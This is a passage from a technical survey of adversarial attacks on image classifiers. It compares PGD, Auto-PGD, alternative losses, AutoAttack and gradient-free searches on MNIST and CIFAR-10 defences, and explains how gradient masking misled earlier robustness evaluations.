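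$$t = p - q,\qquad y = p,\qquad p \ge 0,\quad q \ge 0,\quad p\,q = 0,$$

which describes the ReLU exactly without a binary variable. If t = −0.5, for instance, then p = 0 and q = 0.5. A nonlinear solver looks for the highest margin under these constraints. Like PGD, it can stop at a local maximum, but every point it finds is a real image with a real network output.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found margins this way that were markedly closer to the worst case than PGD's, over budgets spanning up to three orders of magnitude. The other limit caps how much higher the margin can go, so the interval, unlike a verifier's yes-or-no answer, also shows how far a PGD endpoint can be from the worst case, even when PGD has already fooled the network.

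All these comparisons use networks that a verifier can handle. Zhang and colleagues intend BaB-Attack for networks whose robustness someone needs to know precisely, not for large vision models, which the best verifiers at the time could not handle. For such models, the main check on PGD is whether another attack succeeds on images where PGD failed.

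## What stronger attacks find that PGD misses

PGD can miss an existing adversarial example because of its search or its objective. The search may stop where the cross-entropy is well below its maximum. The objective is at fault when the cross-entropy is highest at a point the model classifies correctly, because even a search that finds the maximum would then fail.

Suppose the perturbation ball contains two points, A and B. At A, the true class has probability 0.35 and the other nine classes share the rest equally, at about 0.07 each. The network classifies A correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.05. At B, the true class has probability 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, so the network misclassifies B, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy will pick A over B and miss the error. The margin loss ranks B above A, at 0.20 versus −1.58.

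A perfect search can make this mistake only if the worst-case cross-entropy is at most ln 10, because a point with higher loss is always misclassified. An attack can also guard against it by checking whether each point it passes through is misclassified, as the version of PGD in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* does. The choice of objective also matters in practice because its gradient determines the direction of every step.

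### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein blame many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size. The best size differs from network to network, and no single size suits both the start of a run, when pixels have far to go, and the end, when they hop around their best values. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run, and the user chooses only the number of steps. With 100 steps, it works like this:

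1. The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the ball. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient lands at one end of its interval.
2. From then on, each step has momentum. Auto-PGD works out where an ordinary PGD step would lead, goes three-quarters of the way there, and adds a quarter of its previous move.
3. After steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, it checks its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
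4. Whenever it halves the step size, it goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

With η for the current step size, the momentum step is

$$z = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big),\qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big).$$

Suppose an MNIST pixel has an original value of 0.5 and may range from 0.2 to 0.8. If its gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 0.8. If the gradient then turns negative, an ordinary step of the same size would move it back to 0.2, but with momentum it moves to 0.8 − 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.425. Later halvings of the step size shrink these swings, and seven halvings reduce it from 2ε to ε/64.

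Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some from Mądry and colleagues and others from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a different loss. They ran fixed-step PGD, with the same momentum as Auto-PGD, for 1,000 steps on 1,000 test images and tried seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. They gave Auto-PGD budgets of 25 to 1,000 steps. Fixed-step PGD levelled off at a lower average cross-entropy, whatever its step size, than Auto-PGD reached with any of its budgets. With a larger budget, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the attack spent longer exploring with large steps.

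So a flat loss curve does not show that PGD has found the best maximum that gradient methods can reach. The runs in the histograms of Mądry and colleagues had also stopped improving. But we can't tell from Auto-PGD's higher average loss whether it reached different maxima or, with its smaller steps, got closer to the same ones.

Auto-PGD reduced accuracy only slightly more than the best fixed-step version of PGD. With 100 steps and five restarts, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 90.29% of test images correctly under the fixed-step attack and 89.40% under Auto-PGD. For their CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 44.81% and 44.56%.

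### Starting points with different outputs

Restarts help only if they lead PGD to different points. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) noticed that random points in the ball can differ in every pixel and still give almost the same logits. Before each PGD run, they therefore draw ten random weights between −1 and 1, one per class, take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and start PGD from the resulting point. In the first version of their paper, they report that this lowered the accuracy of recently proposed defences by 1 to 17%.

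The final version, *Diversity can be Transferred*, measures how far apart the logits are at two starts on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The average distance was 0.38 for ordinary random starts and 6.41 for the new starts. Taking two ordinary PGD steps from random starts raised it only to 0.43. With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation, the new starts lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues from 46.06% to 44.45%. On their MNIST network, accuracy fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%.

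Ordinary random starts give such similar logits because a random change to the image moves the logits much less than the worst-case change. Suppose the difference between two logits is nearly linear in the pixels, with gradient g. A uniformly random change shifts this difference by an amount with standard deviation ε‖g‖₂/√3, while the largest possible shift is ε‖g‖₁. If all the entries of g have the same size, the first is 1/√(3d) of the second, or about 1/96 on CIFAR-10. Since random starts typically shift the difference by only about 1% of the maximum, the same wrong class will usually have the highest logit among the wrong classes at all of them. PGD then tends to move towards that class every time, even if a different one would have given an error.

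On CIFAR-10, 100,000 random restarts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they may explore only one or two of the nine possible wrong classes. The limits on the size of a missed basin still hold, since the restarts are independent draws.

*Diversity can be Transferred* explains the larger gain on CIFAR-10 differently, suggesting that a more non-linear network widens the gap between diversity in pixels and diversity in outputs. The measurements in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss* are evidence against this. There, Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of the logits at random points of the ball and found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear, while the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was not. Their finding is consistent with the calculation above, which assumes a nearly linear network.

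### Searching without gradients

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), uses no gradients. It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if the network's outputs move closer to an error. Croce and Hein ran it once on each image, with 5,000 trials per run.

Croce and Hein ran their gradient attacks and Square Attack, which does not use gradients, on nine published MNIST defences. Square Attack left the lowest accuracy on eight of them and tied for lowest on the ninth. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.56%, compared with 89.40% for Auto-PGD with five restarts. On their CIFAR-10 network, however, Square Attack left an accuracy of 53.10%, about nine points higher than the best gradient attack did. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also found Square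 Attack the weakest of four attacks on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The paper treats this as the normal result, because an attack that can use gradients should do better unless the gradients are unreliable.

The thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer may explain the exception. PGD doesn't change a pixel that is below the threshold, even if a large change would raise it above, whereas Square Attack tries the large change directly.

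This result seems to count against the first-order conjecture. Square Attack uses less information than PGD, only the network's outputs, yet it found more adversarial examples at these budgets. With enough restarts, though, PGD can find nearly all of them. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD's step rule and loss, ran it with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, and reduced accuracy to 88.21%. On this network, PGD seems to miss adversarial examples because their basins of attraction are small, not because no gradient leads to them.

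### The cross-entropy gradient

Even a good search depends on the gradient of the loss. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels gives

$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j = \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to one. Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's, weighted by its probability. These weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain of the true class.

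PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient hurts the attack only when it rounds to zero. In the usual 32-bit format, the true class's probability p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the logit of a single rival class is about 17 below the true logit. The factor p_y − 1 is then zero, and the gradient no longer contains a term that lowers the true logit. If the rival logits fall much further behind, their probabilities also round to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow.

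Croce and Hein found that PGD on the cross-entropy greatly overestimated the robustness of a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classified 81.30% of images correctly without an attack, and six versions of fixed-step PGD and Auto-PGD all reduced this only to 78.94%. The choice of search method made little difference because almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. When the best fixed-step version maximised the margin loss instead, accuracy dropped to 40.21%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves the network's decisions unchanged, also made cross-entropy PGD far more effective.

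The weights also affect the attack when nothing is rounded to zero. If several wrong classes are about equally likely, PGD pushes toward all of them at once, which is how a run can end at a point like A. If two wrong classes require opposite changes to a pixel, the step follows the class with the larger product of probability and gradient, which may not be the class that can overtake the true one.

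### Losses based on logit differences

The margin loss avoids the probabilities altogether. Its gradient is that of z_i − z_y for whichever wrong class i is currently in the lead, so it does not fade when the network is confident. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and a designer could shrink them until the computer rounded this gradient to zero as well. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio,

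$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the true class has logit 5, the leading rival 4 and the next class 1. The ratio is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves it unchanged. Like the margin loss, it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0, and raising it brings the runner-up closer to the true class in comparison with the class in third place.

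Both losses push towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, though another class may be a better target. The MultiTargeted attack from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss* instead picks one wrong class t for each run and maximises z_t − z_y throughout. With ten classes, nine runs cover every wrong class, and they always find the worst case if the network is linear within the ball, as explained earlier.

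Gowal and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with MultiTargeted on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input. Among the inputs that had an adversarial example, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always did. PGD's success rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. This matters for robust networks because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within the attacker's reach.

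On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD with the same 180,000 gradient computations per image. On a TRADES network, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 53.07% and tuned PGD to 53.70%. Extra restarts had stopped helping ordinary PGD, and MultiTargeted with one run per wrong class did better than PGD with hundreds of restarts. Output-diversified starts, as tuned by Tashiro and colleagues, lowered accuracy on the Mądry network to 44.00% with only 3,000 gradient computations. Both methods make PGD try several wrong classes but have little else in common, so trying several classes is probably what ordinary restarts lacked on CIFAR-10.

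On MNIST, where restarts matter more than the choice of loss, ordinary PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the attack that targets each class separately. A single logit difference can have many local maxima on such a non-linear network, and dividing the restarts among nine classes leaves fewer for each.

Aiming at the right class does not always help, because the margin is the rival's logit minus the true logit, and the gradients of these two terms can conflict. Ma and colleagues (2020) called this problem imbalanced gradients. In an invented example, the attacker controls one number t between −1 and 1. The rival's logit changes by −t. The true logit falls by 3t as t rises from 0 to 0.1 and is constant elsewhere. From any start with t > 0, the attack ends at t = 0.1, where the margin has risen by only 0.2. At t = −1 it would have risen by 1. The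 true logit's steep drop between 0 and 0.1 outweighs the rival's gradient there and keeps the attack from reaching t = −1. An attack that first maximises the rival's logit alone does reach it, and Ma and colleagues likewise proposed attacking the two terms separately before combining them.

Switching losses during a run is another way to avoid such traps. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that combining the cross-entropy with the margin loss or the ratio loss in the same run always made PGD stronger. The average gains were 1.05 and 1.39 percentage points. The margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but it did worse than the cross-entropy on some networks.

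### Search and objective on 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared the two causes of failure on 43 published defences, of which 31 were for CIFAR-10, nine for MNIST and three for datasets with more classes. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows the average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

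| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Taken at face value, the results show that the objective matters far more than the search. Auto-PGD improves the cross-entropy attack by 0.84 points, and replacing the cross-entropy with the ratio loss gains another 5.47 points.

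But the networks contribute unevenly to this average. On eight of them, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 11 to 85 points lower with the ratio loss than with the cross-entropy. Those eight account for the entire 5.47 points, and on the other 35 the two losses performed equally on average. The most extreme, a CIFAR-10 network, kept 85.58% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.49% under the ratio attack. Croce and Hein attribute several of the odd results in this comparison to gradient masking. For a network with ordinary gradients, the choice between these two losses makes little difference on average, though it can still change accuracy by a point or two in either direction.

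The two adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues are among the 35, and the ratio loss did worse than the cross-entropy on both. The table also includes FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step PGD, cross-entropy | 90.29% | 44.81% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.40% | 44.56% |
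| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 89.75% | 46.03% |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss, nine target classes | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |

The last row is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn: Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy from one start, Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the ratio loss, FAB, and Square Attack. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance so nobody has to tune the attack to a particular defence.

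Combining attacks helps because different attacks fail on different networks. On MNIST, nearly all of AutoAttack's success came from Square Attack, and the other three attacks added only six images in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was the weakest of the four, and the attack using the targeted ratio loss came within a quarter of a percentage point of the combined result.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, the 43 above and six tested with a limit on the ℓ2 length of the change. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13. The exception was Qin and colleagues' locally linear CIFAR-10 network, for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. They had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which suggests that stronger testing could have prevented many of the other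 overestimates.

### How much PGD missed on the original networks

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack two of their adversarially trained networks and later published the weights. The results can be used to compare PGD with years of attempts to beat it. When the *MNIST challenge* (2017) stopped taking submissions in May 2022, the best attack had reduced the network's accuracy to 88.00%. In the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), the best attack listed in August 2018 reduced accuracy to 44.71%, and later papers lowered this to 44.00%.

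The "missed" columns below compare each attack with the lowest accuracy in the same column. Without an attack, the MNIST network is right on 98.53% of test images, so the best attack broke 10.53% of them. A single PGD run broke 6.01%, so it missed at least 43% of the vulnerable images. The shares are lower limits because some images may have adversarial examples that nobody has found.

| Attack | MNIST | Missed | CIFAR-10 | Missed |
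|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 92.52% | 43% | 47.04% | 7% |
| PGD with restarts | 89.62% | 15% | 45.21% | 3% |
| Tuned PGD, many restarts | 88.21% | 2% | 44.51% | 1% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 5% | 44.04% | 0.1% |
| MultiTargeted combined with margin loss | 88.36% | 3% | 44.03% | 0.1% |
| Tuned output-diversified starts | 88.13% | 1% | 44.00% | – |
| Best entry in the MNIST challenge | 88.00% | – | | |

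The MNIST runs in the first two rows used 100 steps, with 50 restarts in the second. The CIFAR-10 runs used 20 steps, with 10 restarts in the second.

One run of PGD is clearly not enough on MNIST, but with enough computation PGD comes within 0.2 points of the best attack on MNIST and within about half a point on CIFAR-10. This supports the first-order conjecture only in a weak form, where "PGD" means a well-tuned attack with hundreds or thousands of restarts, and not in the form people rely on when they run PGD once with 20 or 40 steps. The support is also indirect, because Gowal and colleagues tuned the loss and the step rule as well as the number of restarts, so their attack is not quite the PGD that Mądry and colleagues had in mind.

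The strongest attacks also tend to break the same images. When Gowal and colleagues combined tuned PGD, MultiTargeted and a mixture of the two on the MNIST network, the combination broke only three more images out of 10,000 than the best single attack. This may mean that few adversarial examples remain to be found, but attacks that rely on the same gradients could also miss the same examples.

For some other networks, proofs limit how many vulnerable images an attack could have missed. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests came with a proof that at least 93.32% of test images are safe at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it missed at most 13% of the vulnerable images. Fixed-step PGD with five restarts left 94.98% correctly classified, so it missed between 23% and 33%. These miss rates are close to the exact rates for other certified MNIST networks at the same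 ε.

### RobustBench in 2026

The main public record for newer CIFAR-10 networks is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. In April 2026, the network in first place kept 73.71% accuracy at ε = 8/255, and the network of Mądry and colleagues was 79th, at 44.04%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network first.

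AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date. For 83 of the 99 entries on RobustBench, the lowest reported accuracy is the same as AutoAttack's, although this may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack. For 11 others, adding MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or 1 to 13 test images.

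Differences of this size are smaller than the effect of common shortcuts in testing. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench.

For one entry, a small CIFAR-10 network trained for verification, AutoAttack's result can also be compared with a proven bound. The network classified 44.73% of images correctly without an attack and 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%. AutoAttack therefore missed at most about 3% of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable to attack. No comparable proof exists for the large networks at the top of the table.

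The remaining five entries have much larger gaps, of up to 11 points. One network kept 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient for one of the network's components lowered this to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial examples from the network it was built on. The largest drop, from 18.50% to 7.40%, came mostly from running the gradient-free Square Attack 30 times on a network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes.

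## Networks whose loss surface misleads PGD

On most of the networks discussed so far, PGD with enough restarts came within a few points of the best known attack. On some others, it misses nearly every adversarial example. The usual reason is gradient masking, where the network's gradients do not lead an attack to the adversarial examples. Such a network can have high accuracy under PGD but almost no robustness.

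### How a surface can trap PGD

The simplest problem is a flat region, where the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. Rounding causes this in very confident networks, and so does any step-shaped function inside a network, because a step is flat everywhere except at the jump.

A surface can also be covered in small peaks that stop PGD when its steps are short, like the function 2 + t + 0.1·cos(100t) from the section on theory. Its gradient points towards the global maximum at only 53% of points. Longer steps jump from one ripple to another, so the attack resembles a random search with a slight bias towards the maximum. This works better than climbing the nearest ripple, but it takes many more steps than a smooth slope would.

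Finally, the high maxima may have basins of attraction so small that a few dozen restarts usually miss them all.

### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three defences whose training loss includes a penalty on the logits. Here f(x) denotes the logits of image x, D measures the difference between two sets of logits, m is the number of images in a training batch and λ is the weight of the penalty.

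Adversarial logit pairing compares each image $x_i$ with its adversarial version $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

Clean logit pairing compares random pairs of unperturbed images:

$$\frac{2\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_{i+m/2})\big).$$

Logit squeezing drops the pairs and penalises large logits directly.

Clean logit pairing is an odd defence because its penalty mostly pulls together the logits of different digits, which the network has to keep apart. With ten equally common digits, about nine random pairs in ten show different digits. Kannan and colleagues included it only to measure how much of the benefit came from the pairing loss, and were surprised that it worked. They then guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, which led them to logit squeezing.

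Clean pairing and squeezing don't need adversarial images, so they take far less compute than adversarial training. Both relied on adding Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, a squeezed network kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01. Under the same attack, adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images reached 93.2%, and adversarial logit pairing reached 96.4%.

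Small logits alone cannot explain the 86.4%, because dividing all the logits by a constant leaves every decision unchanged and, as the previous section described, can make PGD more effective. Either the squeezed network was fairly robust or its loss surface had changed shape.

### What a grid search and 10,000 restarts found

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tried to settle this in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Kannan and colleagues had not released their clean-pairing and squeezing networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They tested many combinations of step size and number of steps on 1,000 random test images, then repeated a strong combination from many random starts.

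On MNIST, the attack used 200 steps of about 0.2, two-thirds of the perturbation budget of 0.3, instead of the default 40 steps of 0.01. With 10,000 restarts, it took two million gradient steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the default attack.

| MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | No attack | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, 1 start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
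| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Almost none of the squeezed network's apparent robustness was real. Changing the step size and the number of steps removed about half of it, and the restarts removed nearly all the rest. The adversarially trained network lost only 7.2 points under the same changes to the attack.

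Default PGD was about equally bad at finding adversarial examples on the squeezed and adversarially trained networks. Among the images that the strongest attack broke, it missed 70% on the squeezed network and 66% on the adversarially trained one. Its accuracy estimate for adversarial training was still roughly right, because only 109 of the 1,000 images had an adversarial example that any of these attacks could find.

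On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used ε = 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. The default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, and the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4/255.

| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 16/255 | No attack | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, 1 start | Tuned PGD, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
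| Adversarial logit pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing scored well above adversarial training under default PGD but below it under the tuned attack. Adversarial training also lost more than half of its measured accuracy under the tuned attack, probably because the default runs were too short rather than because of its loss surface. Like the seven-step runs of Mądry and colleagues, the default attack could not move a pixel across its full interval. Once the runs were long enough, 99 more starts lowered the accuracy by only 0.9 points.

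Adversarial logit pairing is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy ended four points above that of adversarial training. On MNIST, adding it to training on half clean and half adversarial images raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9%, but adding it to full adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach and colleagues think it may provide some robustness, but they cannot rule out that part of the gain comes from a distorted loss surface. The accuracy of one adversarial-pairing network that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

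### Histograms that are not narrow

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted histograms like those Mądry and colleagues had published. For each of 16 test digits, they showed the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on the MNIST network with clean logit pairing, with a vertical line at ln 10, the loss above which an error is certain.

For some digits, PGD reached a high loss only from certain starting points. A single run on such a digit usually ends at a poor local maximum, and 20 runs may all do the same.

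The 2017 histograms were narrow for every image and network shown. Both experiments maximised the cross-entropy on MNIST digits with the same budget and random starts, and differed mainly in how the networks had been trained. The concentration of local maxima is therefore a property of particular networks, not of the cross-entropy, and nobody can assume it holds for a new defence without running the restarts again. A wide histogram is easier to interpret than a narrow one because it shows directly that one run is not enough.

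### The ICLR 2018 defences

Logit pairing distorts the loss surface as a side effect of training. Other defences block the gradient by design, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed, without proofs, robustness to an attacker who knows the network completely. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the defences' own papers.

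Thermometer encoding, a CIFAR-10 defence, shows how such a break works. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and at 0.7 the code jumps. Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output with the real code, but replaced each step with a ramp when they computed the gradient:

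$$\text{step: } \begin{cases}1 & x > k/10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \text{ramp: } \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\,0),\,1\big).$$

The ramp's gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack can use it to choose which way to move each pixel. Thermometer encoding alone had kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under its designers' attack, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

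Similar changes to the attack also overcame two other kinds of obstacle. One CIFAR-10 defence switched off units at random, which made every gradient noisy. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another, PixelDefend, ran a long optimisation to clean each image before classifying it, and gradients vanished as they were propagated back through the optimisation. When the attack treated the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged, accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with a similar one from a generative network, was the one that partly survived, with 55% accuracy.

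Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracies claimed for the two remaining defences, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. They believe adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. It adds no steps, randomness or long chains of computation to the network, and Mądry and colleagues had already run the tests that would have exposed obfuscated gradients.

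Masking still occurs. Two examples described earlier are the network on the April 2026 RobustBench list whose output jumps abruptly, and the one that Walter and colleagues made overconfident in 2025 by rescaling its last layer.

### The MNIST network that thresholds its pixels

Adversarial training does not rule out gradient masking. It lowers the loss on the images that PGD finds, and that loss can fall either because the network is robust or because its loss surface keeps PGD from finding adversarial images. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had already reported masking after training on one-step attacks (see the next section). The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows that PGD training can also mask gradients, depending on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

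Mądry and colleagues found that each of the three active filters in its first layer, which cut off low pixel values, had a single non-zero weight. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate filters for one of the published networks, where x is a pixel value:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.6\,(x-0.3)\big),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.34\,(x-0.3)\big),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.86\,(x-0.7)\big).$$

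The thresholds fit the budget of 0.3 exactly. An attacker can raise a blank pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and all three filters still output zero. An inked pixel can fall from 1 to at most 0.7, which stays above the lower threshold and does not cross the upper one. Because most MNIST pixels are blank or fully inked, almost no filter output switches on or off inside the ball. The loss inside the ball is rather flat but smooth, and PGD can climb it.

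If the limit is on the ℓ2 length of the whole change, the attacker can change a few pixels by a lot. With a limit of 2, the attacker can raise 16 blank pixels to 0.5, well past the lower threshold. But the filters' gradient is zero at a blank pixel, so it gives PGD no information about which 16 pixels to choose.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect on 1,000 test images, using a network of the same design that they had trained on PGD at ε = 0.3. They compared PGD attacks, run with 100 steps and 40 restarts, with attacks that use only the predicted class, not gradients. For the limit on the sum of all pixel changes (the ℓ1 limit), they used their own variant of PGD.

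| Limit on the change | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under a gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by 0.3 | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| ℓ2 length of 2 | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| Sum of changes of 10 | 66.9% | 15.0% |

The same weights give useful gradients in the box and misleading ones in the other two sets. Gradient masking therefore depends on the perturbation set as well as the network, and a successful test in one perturbation ball is weak evidence about another.

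Misleading gradients had already led researchers to overestimate robustness. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with ℓ2-bounded PGD and reported significant resistance, with quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 perturbation norm of 4.5. But Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that this defence was highly susceptible to ℓ2 perturbations and did not do much better than rounding every pixel to black or white.

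The thresholds may also cause trouble inside the box, at the grey pixels along the edges of strokes. A pixel with an original value of 0.1 can range from 0 to 0.4. A random start leaves it below the threshold of 0.3 three times out of four, and the filters then give PGD no gradient for raising it. If an error required ten such pixels to be above the threshold, only about one random start in a million would put them all there. The example is invented, but such an effect would explain why restarts help so much on this network.

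Training on ℓ2-limited PGD did not produce thresholding. The resulting network kept 74.7% accuracy under that attack, less than the 78.1% of the thresholding network, which had never trained against it. Thresholds would have given a lower training loss, but training reached a different solution. Its robustness was real, since it still kept 71.8% accuracy under all the ℓ2 attacks together. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three kinds of change at once, however, the networks learned thresholds again. The better of the two kept 75.7% under ℓ2-limited PGD but only 52.4% when they combined all the attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found that MNIST networks with thresholding filters tended to be the ones that gradient-free ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks could break.

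### Checks for masking, and what they miss

Running PGD with more steps and more restarts exposed the weakness of logit squeezing, and anyone who can run PGD can run this check. It works when some starting points lead to an adversarial example, but not when the gradient is zero or misleading almost everywhere. The thresholding network kept 78.1% accuracy against Tramèr and Boneh's 40 restarts, and no number of restarts would help PGD attack thermometer encoding without the ramp.

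Raising the perturbation budget tests whether the attack works. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the image, so if accuracy does not fall to zero, the attack is failing. A larger ball also contains the smaller one, so accuracy should never rise with ε. The good ℓ2 accuracy at 4.5 could have been a warning, because Mądry and colleagues noted that changes of about that size can confuse people. But a network can pass this check and still mask its gradients at the budget of interest, if larger changes happen to move the attack past the region where the gradients are masked.

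Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, proposed searching without the network's gradients. Their method, SPSA, estimates a slope from the outputs alone. It draws random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, moves the image a distance c along each vector and back, and averages the differences in the loss J:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+c\,v_i)-J(x-c\,v_i)}{2c}\,v_i.$$

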